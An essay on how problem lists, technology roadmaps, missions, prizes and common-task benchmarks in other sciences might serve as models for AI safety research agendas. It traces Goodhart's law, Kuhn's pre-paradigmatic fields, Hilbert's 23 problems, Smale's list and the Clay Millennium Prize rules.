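# Problem Lists and Technology Roadmaps in Other Sciences as Models for AI Safety

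## What problem lists, roadmaps and missions are, and how to judge them

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that act against the intentions of their developers and users. One part of it, alignment, aims to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The field is young, its researchers disagree about which problems matter most, and the systems they study change from year to year. Many researchers have responded by publishing lists of open problems, roadmaps and programme plans. They often cite precedents from older sciences, such as the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert posed in 1900 and the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the whole of human DNA. Unlike Hilbert's list, the genome project had a deadline and money to hand out. Whether either is a good model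 depends on what it was for and whether it succeeded, and success is harder to establish than it looks.

### Six formats

A problem list is a published set of unsolved questions that its authors want others to work on. One person can write it, but panels have become common. The James Lind Alliance, a British body, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in partnerships to rank medical research topics. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) describes the fixed procedure they follow. A survey collects unanswered questions, the partnership sorts them into a longlist of 40 to 70, a second survey cuts that to 20 or 30, and a workshop picks the Top 10. Some panels also restrict what may go on the list. *Generation of Priority Research Questions to Inform Conservation Policy and Management* describes a Canadian exercise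 whose organisers asked for questions that a realistic study could answer, that depended on facts rather than value judgments, and that needed more than a yes or no.

A technology roadmap sets out the performance a technology should reach by certain dates and the obstacles to remove by then. According to Garcia's *Introduction to technology roadmapping*, an industry has to agree on performance targets, the alternative technologies and milestones for meeting them, and a common path for research and development. This assumes that the firms already know what counts as an improvement in their product.

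A mission is a funded effort with one stated goal and usually a deadline. *Governing missions* summarises the criteria that the economist Mariana Mazzucato proposed in a 2018 report to the European Commission. A mission should be bold but realistic, cut across disciplines, allow several bottom-up solutions, and have a measurable, time-bound target. Such a target was easy to set for the Moon landing. As the OECD observes, current missions mix technological goals with societal ones, and it is harder to tell when a societal goal has been met.

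A grand challenge is a named obstacle whose removal would make a large practical benefit possible. European policy documents use the phrase more loosely, for broad societal problems within which missions set concrete goals.

An inducement prize is money promised to whoever first meets a stated criterion. Looser versions reward the best entry in a contest, sometimes with a medal. The Royal Agricultural Society of England ran such contests for a century, announcing the categories a year ahead and testing the entries on working farms. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) recounts how the society's judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine in 1877 because no entry worked well enough, then awarded it the following year to an improved American machine.

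A common task is a shared dataset and scoring rule on which rival teams compete. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) lists its components as public training data, enrolled competitors and a referee who scores entries on test data that the competitors never see. To show why the referee matters, Kutz and colleagues trained a neural network to fit a simple curve from 1,000 random starting points. Every run fitted the training data about equally well, but outside the range of that data the error varied from about 29 to 185. A team that marked its own work could report only the best run. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the American defence research agency DARPA adopted the format in the late 1980s. Researchers had kept promising the agency machine translation or object recognition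 within a few years, and its staff had trouble telling whether there had been any progress.

The table gives typical answers to four practical questions about each format. Real plans often mix two or more of them.

| Format | Who writes it | Who pays for the work | What counts as success | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem list | One researcher, or a panel | Nobody in particular; researchers seek their own grants | An answer that specialists accept | Seldom, often never |
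| Technology roadmap | Firms in one industry, jointly | The firms, sometimes with public money | Stated performance by a stated date | On a regular cycle |
| Mission | A government or other large funder | The same funder | One goal, ideally measurable | At the deadline, or when priorities shift |
| Grand challenge | A funder with scientific advisers | The same funder, through grants | Removal of the obstacle | With a new round of grants |
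| Inducement prize | A sponsor | Entrants first; the sponsor pays only winners | A criterion that judges apply | With each new contest |
| Common task | A funding agency or a group of researchers | The organiser for data and referee, teams for their methods | A score on hidden data | When scores approach the ceiling |

The formats differ most in how well they supply a checker, an agreed procedure for deciding whether a proposed solution is correct or a target has been met. A common task has a checker built in, which also shows when the task is no longer a useful test. On MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard it as solved. A medical priority such as "the management of continence problems" has no checker, and somebody must first turn it into a question. One charity told Staley and colleagues about a funder who tried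 to do this without consulting anyone from the partnership. The resulting funding call was so badly worded that nobody could write a proposal for it, and the money went unspent.

### Why influence is hard to measure

The counterfactual effect of a list or plan is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

The James Lind lists show the difficulty on a small scale. In 2019 Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had inside knowledge of 25 of the partnerships or had worked with their results. They found that researchers tended to cite a Top 10 to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. They heard of no one who had changed plans to take up a listed priority or dropped a topic because it was missing from the list. Some people did report a modest effect, saying that a list gave them the confidence to persist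 with a grant application. The interviews are thin evidence, since only three of the interviewees were outside researchers who had used a list. The partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss counted nine funded projects on its priorities, but some of them would probably have gone ahead anyway, and the count cannot show how many.

A high completion rate does not show that a list changed what researchers did. In 2015 a network for research in children's emergency medicine drew up priorities by surveying its own members. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that most have since been studied across several hospitals, but acknowledges that the professionals involved may have had research agendas of their own. The list may have led hospitals to run trials together that none could have run alone, or it may have recorded what members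 already planned to do.

Problem lists tend to include work that is already under way, and a study of conservation science suggests why. In 2008 a group of scientists and practitioners chose 100 priority questions for protecting biodiversity. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, later asked 222 people to score the questions for relevance and counted the review articles on each. Respondents gave higher scores to topics they knew well, and questions with higher scores had somewhat more reviews (a correlation of 0.29). Jucker and colleagues could not tell whether researchers work hardest on the most pressing problems or come to see the problems they work on as pressing. By July 2016, 229 papers had cited the list, 70 of them to justify research on a topic in it. Such a citation shows that an author knew of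 the list, but not that the list prompted the study.

Survivorship bias also leads people to expect too much of a new problem list, because they judge the format by its famous examples. People looking for a precedent cite Hilbert's list, which is famous because so much came of it. They overlook the 35 "100 questions" papers that Jucker and colleagues found in the environmental sciences between 2006 and 2016.

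Occasionally the way prizes are administered happens to allow a proper comparison. The Royal Agricultural Society's contests drew 15,032 entries between 1839 and 1939 and led to 1,986 awards. The Society may have aimed its prizes at machinery that inventors were already improving. But from 1856 to 1872 it rotated them among three classes of machinery in an order fixed in 1855, so the choice of class did not depend on what was fashionable that year. Brunt and colleagues found that prizes were still associated with more patenting in their class, and that the effects of money and of the gold medal were larger in these years than over the whole period. Inventors were not measurably more likely to switch into a class because it had a prize, which is evidence against the idea that the prizes merely moved effort around. The Society came to dislike the rotation, complaining in its journal in 1868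 about waiting perhaps two years to announce an improvement, and later abandoned it.

Even this result may not generalize. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand prizes from another British body, the Royal Society of Arts, and finds that inventors of commercially valuable things usually patented them instead of seeking prizes. The Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize. This difference in rules may explain much of the difference in results.

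We should start with low expectations for a problem list that comes with no funding. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used US National Institutes of Health records to estimate what it takes to move scientists to a new topic, and found that even a small shift requires substantial funding. Scientists respond far more readily to calls close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's summary. Myers adds that targeted grants may still pay for themselves, because more productive scientists pursue them. A list might more easily move students and newcomers, who have less to give up than the established scientists in the study, but Myers's estimates don't cover them.

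### Four questions for each case

Comparison is still possible, because the same four questions apply to every case, from Hilbert's problems to the roadmaps for quantum computers.

1. What did the list or plan change in people's choice of work? A mention in a grant application is weak evidence. A researcher who switched topics, a student who entered the field or a budget that moved is much better.
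2. What did it produce? By-products count. The James Lind partnership on tinnitus noticed that there were no clinical guidelines for children with the condition, and brought together a group to draft some.
3. What did it crowd out? This is the hardest to see, because the missing work has no record. The leader of one partnership remarked that some basic science questions, possibly the key ones, would never come up in such an exercise.
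4. How good is the evidence? A comparison with topics or people that the plan did not reach is best, and rare. Testimony about changed plans comes next, then counts of citations or solved problems. Reputation comes last.

### Goodhart's law

The easiest way to judge what a plan produced is to count something, usually a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what people want. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart pointed out that monetary measures broke down once central banks adopted them as targets. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces this version to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

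How bad this gets depends on the kind of error in the proxy. Suppose the measure is M = G + D, where G is the real goal and D is the discrepancy between the two. If very large values of D are extremely rare, a very high M still mostly indicates a high G. If D has a long tail, meaning that huge discrepancies occasionally occur, the highest values of M come mainly from D, and pushing M further selects for error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pursuing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They find that dependence does not change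 the nature of the effect when both have thin tails. So a crude proxy can be safe to pursue if its errors are bounded, and a refined one can be dangerous if there is some rare way to score very high while achieving nothing.

Common tasks are the most exposed, because entrants compete on the score. A referee computes the average error over n test items, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the model, yᵢ the right answer for item xᵢ, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this average estimates the error on new cases if the test items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from the same population as the new cases, and are numerous enough. Claiming that a field is making progress on, say, recognising images in general takes extra assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. Competition can undermine the first condition, that the test items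 are independent of the model. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists some of the ways: training on public data that contain the test items, selective reporting, and tuning a system to its raters' tastes.

Even when a solution can be checked perfectly, it may not achieve the goal of the research. A mathematical proof is right or wrong, but Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, told Leiden University (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. On that view, a solved problem is a proxy for what people learn by solving it. Scholze was welcoming the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians on AI in their subject. The Next Web reports that one concern in the declaration is that questions may get priority because they suit automation, not because experts think they are deep.

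### Fields without a paradigm

Lists, roadmaps and prizes all assume that somebody can name the right problems. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives reasons to doubt that anyone can do this in a young field. Kuhn used the word paradigm for an achievement, such as Newton's work on optics, that draws researchers away from rival schools and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm supplies both puzzles and the tools for solving them.

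A pre-paradigmatic field has no agreed basic theory, methods or standards of success. Kuhn describes two examples in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*. Before Newton, each writer on optics felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. The study of electricity in the early eighteenth century had almost as many theories as important experimenters. With no theory to sort them, all facts seem equally relevant. Early accounts of electricity almost never mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect looked mechanical. It later proved to be electrical repulsion.

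In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn says that a puzzle has an assured solution and rules that limit what counts as one. A paradigm lets a community choose problems that it can assume are puzzles. Kuhn notes that the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, often are not puzzles. He compares them to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. A list written before a field has a paradigm may contain several such problems, and no one can yet say which they are. It is also likely to be the list of one school. Industrial planners face a milder version of this difficulty. Beck, Boyack and colleagues, in *Bringing the Fuzzy Front End into Focus*, call technology planning relatively straightforward in established areas, in contrast to emerging ones, where the applications are still embryonic.

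Kuhn treats medicine, technology and law as exceptions to part of his scheme, because they exist to serve an outside need and can acquire journals and learned societies without first agreeing on a paradigm. His history also does not imply that a young field should wait before choosing problems. The experimenters who thought electricity was a fluid could barely explain attraction and repulsion, but their theory gave them the idea of bottling it, which led to the Leyden jar. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was so good that his theory became the paradigm. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." A short list of problems built on a partly wrong theory may serve a young field better than a full inventory of what it does not know, as long as work on the list can show where the theory fails.

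## Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900

In the winter of 1899–1900 David Hilbert, a professor at Göttingen, was invited to give a major address at the second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. Thiele's *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* describes how long Hilbert took to choose a subject. He could either answer a lecture Henri Poincaré had given at the previous congress or review open questions. His friend Hermann Minkowski favoured the open questions, writing on 5 January 1900 that with a list of problems for the coming century, "you could have people talking about your lecture decades later." Hilbert was still asking for advice at the end of March. He missed the deadline for the programme and prepared the text while teaching ten hours a week.

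Minkowski and another friend, Adolf Hurwitz, told Hilbert to shorten the talk, so on 8 August he read out only ten problems. All 23 appeared in a Göttingen journal that autumn and in English in 1902. The lecture had a cool reception. *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (Grattan-Guinness, 2000) quotes a report of "a rather desultory discussion" with two comments from the floor. In one, Giuseppe Peano said that his Italian colleagues had essentially solved the second problem already. When Hilbert wrote to Hurwitz about the congress two weeks later, he did not mention his own lecture.

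Thiele also found a 24th problem in Hilbert's notebooks. The problem was to find criteria of simplicity and a way to prove that a given proof is the simplest possible. Hilbert noted that he had meant to include it in the Paris lecture. Nobody knows why he dropped it. He selected the problems for the lecture himself, in a hurry, and probably published the list without a referee.

### Hilbert's criteria for a good problem

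Hilbert (1902) opens *Mathematical Problems*, the printed lecture, by discussing what makes a problem good. He concedes that it is often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance, because the value depends on what science eventually gains from it, but he still offers some tests. The statement should be clear and easy to grasp. The problem should be hard enough to tempt people but not out of reach, "lest it mock at our efforts." Work on it should also lead to further advances. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Hilbert calls it special and apparently unimportant, yet the attempt to prove it led Ernst Kummer to invent ideal numbers, which became central to number theory.

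Hilbert also required a solution to reach its result in a finite number of steps from a finite number of exactly stated hypotheses. A proof that the task is impossible also counted. He was convinced that every definite mathematical problem could be settled in one of these two ways, and declared that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus* (Latin for "we shall not know"). His problems came close to what Kuhn later called puzzles, because mathematicians already agreed on what a proof was and expected an answer to exist.

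Even Hilbert found the test of difficulty hard to apply. A number is algebraic if it is a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, and transcendental otherwise. Hilbert's seventh problem asks whether aᵇ is always transcendental when a and b are algebraic, a is not 0 or 1, and b is irrational. According to Graves's review (2001) of the historian Jeremy Gray's book *The Hilbert Challenge*, Hilbert expected the Riemann hypothesis, and perhaps Fermat's Last Theorem, to be proved before the seventh problem was solved. Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently solved the seventh in 1934, while the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved.

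### How the 23 problems fared

Some of the problems are questions with definite answers. Others are requests for a theory, a classification or a rigorous foundation, and the last is a request to develop the calculus of variations, the study of which curve or surface makes some quantity as small or large as possible. Thiele classes eight of the problems as research programmes and says that mathematicians had completely solved twelve of the other fifteen by 2003. The table sorts the problems slightly differently. Its statuses come from the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026), a survey published in June, except for the status of problem 8. The survey lists that problem as unresolved, but a computer-checked proof of its main part, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

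| Kind of problem | Numbers | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp question | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13, 14, 17, 18, 19, 21 | Is every polynomial that never goes negative a sum of squares of rational functions? (17) | Resolved: 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21. Main part resolved: 8. Resolved in some versions: 5, 13. Complicated: 1, 2, 19 |
| Broad programme | 4, 6, 9, 11, 12, 15, 16, 20, 22 | Give physics a foundation in axioms (6) | Resolved in some cases: 6, 11, 22. Complicated: 9, 15, 20. Unresolved: 12, 16. Too vague: 4 |
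| Call to develop a subject | 23 | Develop the methods of the calculus of variations | No end point |

All seven fully resolved problems are sharp questions, partly by definition, because a task with no stated end can't be finished. This doesn't show that the open-ended programmes achieved less. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, Problem 8 includes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the question of whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle neither.

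Experts disagree about the status of several problems, so any tally of solved problems depends on whose judgment it uses. The Simons Foundation calls the fourth problem, on geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths, too vague to have a clear resolution. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hilbert problems*, which describes the position in 1998, credits A. V. Pogorelov with a final solution in 1973. The Simons Foundation groups the nineteenth problem with two looser ones and calls their status "complicated", while the encyclopedia reports a more or less definitive positive answer to the nineteenth by 1937.

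### Four problems in detail

**The third problem** was the first to be solved. Any two polygons of equal area can be turned into each other by cutting one into pieces and rearranging them. No one had found a general proof of this kind for Euclid's theorem that pyramids of equal base and height have equal volume, and the known proofs relied on an infinite process. Hilbert suspected that cutting could not work, and asked for two tetrahedra of equal base and height where neither could be cut into a finite number of pieces and rearranged into the other.

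His student Max Dehn found them by assigning each solid a quantity that cutting cannot change. In modern terms, one pairs the length of each edge with the angle between the two faces that meet there, and adds up the pairs, counting any angle that is a rational multiple of 180° as zero. A cut may create new edges, but the angles around each of them add up to 180° or 360°, so they contribute nothing. A cube has only right angles, so its total is zero. The angle between faces of a regular tetrahedron is about 70.5°, not a rational multiple of 180°, so its total is not zero and no one can cut it up and reassemble it as a cube.

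The printed list deserves little credit for Dehn's solution. Hilbert wrote in a footnote that Dehn succeeded after the passage was written, and according to the encyclopedia, the solution came before the lecture. The encyclopedia also partly credits a paper R. Bricard published in 1896.

**The second problem** is to prove that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Hilbert had shown that geometry is free of contradictions if arithmetic is, by building a model of geometry out of numbers. There was no more basic theory in which to model arithmetic, so he wanted a direct proof. In the 1920s he specified that the proof should treat mathematics as a system of formulas and rules, and show by elementary, finite reasoning that the rules never produce a contradiction.

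Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a system of axioms with definite rules is consistent (free of contradictions) and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. The finite reasoning Hilbert had in mind seems to fit inside such a system, in which case it cannot prove the consistency of arithmetic as he had hoped. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic in 1936, but with techniques that, according to the encyclopedia, Hilbert would not have allowed. Mathematicians still argue about whether these results answer Hilbert's question. Work on the question produced a new field, proof theory, and helped lead to an exact definition of an algorithm, which Alan Turing gave in 1936 when he showed that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in logic.

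**The tenth problem** asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. These are called Diophantine equations. Hilbert did not define "process", and a positive answer would not have required a definition, because mathematicians would have recognised a working process when they saw one. But proving that no such process exists requires a definition that covers all possible processes, and nobody had one in 1900.

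Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Together they showed that for any set of whole numbers that a computer program can list, there is a Diophantine equation with an adjustable number that is solvable exactly when that number belongs to the set. Logicians already knew that for some of these sets, no program can decide whether a given number belongs. A general test for whether Diophantine equations are solvable would decide this, so no such test can exist. Thiele notes that in the same year another author wrote that the tenth problem was unlikely to be solved soon.

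**The twenty-first problem** shows that specialists can wrongly accept a solution. It concerns linear differential equations whose coefficients become infinite at a few points, called singular points. Solutions followed around such a point and back to the start become combinations of one another, and the rules for these combinations are called the monodromy. Hilbert asked for a proof that some equation of a standard type (the Fuchsian class) exists for any choice of singular points and monodromy.

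In 1908, Josip Plemelj published what mathematicians took for a proof of Hilbert's 21st problem, but Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990. According to the encyclopedia, the answer depends on how one reads the problem. It is yes if the equation may have extra singular points that leave the solutions unchanged when one goes around them, and no otherwise. For most of the century, the check on a proof was the agreement of a few experts, which was a weak check even for a precisely worded question in pure mathematics. A computer can now check every step of a proof, but someone still has to choose which statement to prove.

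### The error in the twelfth problem

Hilbert made a mistake in his twelfth problem. The problem concerns number fields, which are systems of numbers formed by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. An abelian extension of a number field is a larger field built on it whose symmetries give the same result in whichever order they are applied. When the starting field is the fractions, every abelian extension lies inside a field generated by values of a single function, e^(2πix), at fractions x. Hilbert wanted functions that would play the same role for every other starting field.

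He thought one further case was nearly finished, that of fields made by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions. He believed the values of one known function, the elliptic modular function, would suffice there, and wrote that the proof should come without very great difficulty. Schappacher (1998), in *On the History of Hilbert's Twelfth Problem*, shows that the claim is false even if one also allows the roots of unity (the values of the exponential function just mentioned), and recounts how long the error persisted. Rudolf Fueter defended the claim in a 1903 thesis under Hilbert, which contained an error in group theory. Heinrich Weber, who had taught Hilbert, had nearly everything he needed to refute it in a 1908 textbook, but made a mistake at the decisive step. Erich Hecke, another of Hilbert's students, was still reporting in 1912 that Fueter had proved it. Fueter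 himself published a counterexample in 1914.

Hilbert had supervised a second thesis on a related question, by the Japanese mathematician Teiji Takagi. Takagi's results already contained counterexamples to Fueter's, but nobody noticed. Takagi later worked in Japan while the First World War cut off the supply of German journals, and in 1920 he published a correct treatment of this case as part of a general theory.

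Schappacher blames Hilbert's authority for the 14-year delay, an inference from the fact that competent people kept making errors that favoured Hilbert's claim. The group was small, and some of them might have made mistakes anyway. The Simons Foundation says that the misstatement probably slowed progress, but that the problem gave rise to class field theory, now a major branch of number theory. The general question remains open.

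### Vague and sharp problems

Hilbert said he had tried to keep his problems "as definite and special as possible", because he thought such problems attract people most and often have the most lasting influence. Some of his admirers instead praise openness or vagueness. Schappacher thinks a good problem should be open or vague enough to sustain research for a long time. Gray defends the loosely worded entries as "vague for a purpose" in the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026).

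Solving a sharp question can leave little further to study, as happened with the fifth problem. The problem was whether one needs to assume calculus in the theory of continuous groups of transformations, and by 1952 Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin had shown that in the standard version one does not. Gray quotes Jean-Pierre Serre, who had badly wanted to solve it as a young man, saying in 1986 that their solution "all but killed the problem." Serre could think of only one further question in that direction, and he saw no application for it. The third problem was also sharp, but it led to a general theory of when one solid can be cut up to make another.

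The sixth problem is the best argument for vague problems. It asks for axioms for the parts of physics in which mathematics is important, beginning with probability and mechanics. Andrey Kolmogorov supplied axioms for probability in the 1930s. Under mechanics, Hilbert gave mathematicians the narrower task of working out the limiting processes, indicated by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, that might lead from the laws of motion of atoms to the laws of continuous matter. Deng, Hani and Ma did this for a thin gas of hard spheres in *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025).

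Their derivation starts with N balls of diameter ε that obey Newton's laws and bounce off one another, and then takes two limits. In the first, N grows and ε shrinks while the collision rate α = Nε² (in three dimensions) stays fixed. The statistics of a single ball then approach a solution of Boltzmann's equation, which describes how positions and velocities are distributed in a gas. In the second, α goes to infinity, and Boltzmann's equation gives the equations of fluid flow.

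The first limit was the harder one. Boltzmann's reasoning requires that two balls about to collide are statistically independent, and balls that have collided before may not be. In 1975 Lanford proved that the argument holds for a short time, but joining the two limits requires control over times that grow with α. Deng and colleagues proved that repeated collisions have a negligible effect for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. *On particles and waves* (Kenig, 2026), a tribute to Deng, describes the proof. Deng won a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work.

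*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that a thin gas is not a true fluid, and that the problem remains open until someone derives the fluid equations directly and at all densities. Deng and colleagues claim to have solved only the part of the problem that goes through Boltzmann's equation. Kenig says that a direct route is mathematically more demanding, and that progress on it so far has needed extra assumptions such as artificial randomness. Hilbert named Boltzmann's work as the starting point, so going through Boltzmann's equation is a fair reading of his text. But he titled the problem "Mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics", and a theorem about gases cannot settle all of that.

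The sixth problem stayed productive partly because later researchers drew precise questions from its vague wording. Kenig points out that nobody could state the first limit as a clear mathematical question until Harold Grad worked out that Nε² has to stay fixed, and the solvers worked on Grad's question. A vague problem can stay useful for a century if researchers can sharpen it in this way, and in 1900 mathematics had plenty of people with the training and shared standards to do so.

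### How much influence did the list have?

One argument that Hilbert's problems had a large influence is that solving one brought prestige. Hermann Weyl, one of Hilbert's best students, said that anyone who did so entered the "honours class" of mathematicians. People could compete for this honour as they could for the agricultural society's gold medal, though the honour came with no money. Weyl also remarked that mathematicians had often measured their progress by checking which of the problems had been settled.

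Gray thinks the list quickly drew young mathematicians to the problems. He gives the example of Serge Bernstein, who travelled from Paris to Göttingen in 1904 to present his solution of the nineteenth. He also says that Ludwig Bieberbach, whom he calls opportunistic, took up part of the eighteenth for the fame it could bring. These examples are better evidence than a citation count, but they rest largely on Gray's judgement of the mathematicians' motives. Serre's own memory of wanting to solve the fifth is more direct evidence.

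It is harder to say what would have happened without the list. Several of the problems were already well known. The first came from Georg Cantor, the eighth from a paper by Bernhard Riemann, and the twelfth from Leopold Kronecker, and all three would surely have attracted work anyway. The list more likely made a difference to the fourteenth and seventeenth, because they grew out of Hilbert's own research and others were less likely to have posed them. Emil Artin solved the seventeenth in 1927, and Masayoshi Nagata found a counterexample to the fourteenth in 1959. Even for these two problems, the effect of the list is hard to separate from that of the papers behind it.

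Some eminent mathematicians thought the list mattered less than its fame suggests. *The Sayings of the Fathers* (Davis, 2000), a review of a volume of essays inspired by the list, quotes two of the book's editors. Michael Atiyah wrote that people can exaggerate the problems' influence and that Hilbert's own work had much more. Vladimir Arnold called the influence of Poincaré and Weyl "much deeper." Both remarks are opinions, but Arnold had no obvious reason to play down the list, since he shared the credit for solving one version of the thirteenth problem.

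The work of Hilbert's students gives Atiyah some support. Graves reports that Hilbert was restrained about suggesting the problems to them, and Gray says that neither Hilbert nor most of his students worked exclusively on the list. In the early 1900s the students were often drawn instead to what became known as Hilbert space, a kind of geometry with infinitely many dimensions, which came out of Hilbert's research at the time and was not on the list. Several did work on the twelfth problem or the theory around it.

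The list's omissions also make it a weaker guide to the century. Grattan-Guinness points out that Hilbert discussed Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem (how three masses move under their mutual gravity) in his introduction, but put neither on the list. No problem was devoted to numerical mathematics, and there was little applied mathematics beyond the sixth problem, which left out electromagnetism, then a major area of research. Hilbert also largely missed the work of the Italian geometers, apparently because he read Italian badly. Matrix theory, mathematical statistics and mathematical logic are missing too, but Grattan-Guinness excuses this because none of them was yet an established branch of mathematics. Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert's first doctoral student, later judged that few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research.

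Grattan-Guinness suggests that the glamour of the list may have distorted priorities, but he does not identify a field that suffered from these gaps. The omitted subjects flourished, some of them soon afterwards, which suggests that mathematicians did not treat the list as a plan. Hilbert had not offered it as one, and called the problems "merely samples."

Much of the effect probably came from Hilbert's position. He worked at Göttingen, which had the world's leading mathematics department, and Gray told the Simons Foundation that "it's not just the problems, it's the place and the person." The lukewarm discussion in Paris suggests that the lecture alone would not have been enough. Thiele partly credits rapid publication and the American Mathematical Society, which soon supplied a report and a translation.

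Hilbert's standing cannot fully explain his list's influence. Poincaré was at least as eminent, and he surveyed the future of mathematics at the 1908 congress in Rome, but mathematicians never used his survey to measure the field's progress. He did not mention any of Hilbert's problems or number any of his own. One comparison proves little, but this one suggests that Hilbert's lecture was influential partly because its questions were short, numbered and easy to quote.

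## Smale's problems and the Millennium Prize Problems

Near the end of the twentieth century, the International Mathematical Union wanted a successor to Hilbert's list, so Vladimir Arnold wrote on its behalf to a number of mathematicians asking for great problems for the next hundred years. Stephen Smale, who had won the Fields Medal for his work in topology, replied with 18, which he published in 1998 as *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century*. He wrote that he chose problems with simple statements, preferably precise ones with yes-or-no answers. He also had to know each problem at first hand, have found it hard, and believe that a solution, a partial result or even an attempt would matter greatly to mathematics.

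Because Smale required first-hand knowledge of the problems, his list leans heavily towards dynamical systems and the theory of computation, fields he had worked in. He did not always follow his first rule. The 18th problem is to find the limits of human and artificial intelligence, and it is unclear what would count as an answer.

Mathematicians had fully settled three of Smale's 18 problems before 2026. Warwick Tucker used a computer-assisted proof to show that the Lorenz equations, a much simplified model of the weather, have the chaotic attractor that simulations had suggested (problem 14). Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture (problem 2). Pierre Lairez completed an answer to problem 17, on how fast a computer can solve systems of polynomial equations on average. In 2026 AI systems produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (problem 1) and a result on fluid flow that bears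 on problem 15. Smale's list probably deserves little credit for these results, because its best-known problems were already famous and the Clay Mathematics Institute soon offered $1 million prizes for four of them.

### The seven Clay problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced seven Millennium Prize Problems in Paris in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. It focused on "important classic questions that have resisted solution over the years" (Clay Mathematics Institute, *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, 2022) rather than on neglected topics.

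| Problem | Question, roughly | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a closed three-dimensional space can shrink to a point, is the space a sphere? | Perelman proved it in 2002–03 |
| Navier–Stokes | Do the equations for the flow of a viscous fluid always have smooth solutions? | An OpenAI system proved in September that they can break down |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do the zeros that govern the distribution of prime numbers all lie on one line? | Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved it in November |
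| P versus NP | If a computer can check an answer quickly, can it always find one quickly? | No announced solution |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does a certain function reveal how many rational solutions a cubic equation has? | No announced solution |
| Hodge conjecture | Do pieces defined by polynomial equations account for certain features of a space? | No announced solution |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Can the quantum theory behind particle physics have a rigorous basis in which the lightest particle has positive mass? | No announced solution |

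The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) gives three purposes for the prizes: to show the public that mathematics still has many important unsolved problems, to stress the value of working on the deepest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. The institute had listed the same three in 2003. None of them is to get the problems solved sooner, so a quick solution is not by itself a success on the institute's own terms.

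### How a solution wins the prize

The current rules date from 2018 and set out a sequence of steps.

1. **Publication.** The solver publishes a complete solution in a refereed outlet of worldwide repute. The institute accepts no direct submissions. It may relax the conditions on the outlet if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.
2. **Waiting.** At least two years must pass after publication, while other mathematicians examine the work.
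3. **General acceptance.** The institute judges whether mathematicians around the world accept the solution. It may look at independent papers and books about it, conferences on it and awards for it.
4. **Expert examination.** If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area.
5. **Credit.** The institute decides whether to pay one person, several or nobody. It pays special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and it can name those people in the citation or give them a share.

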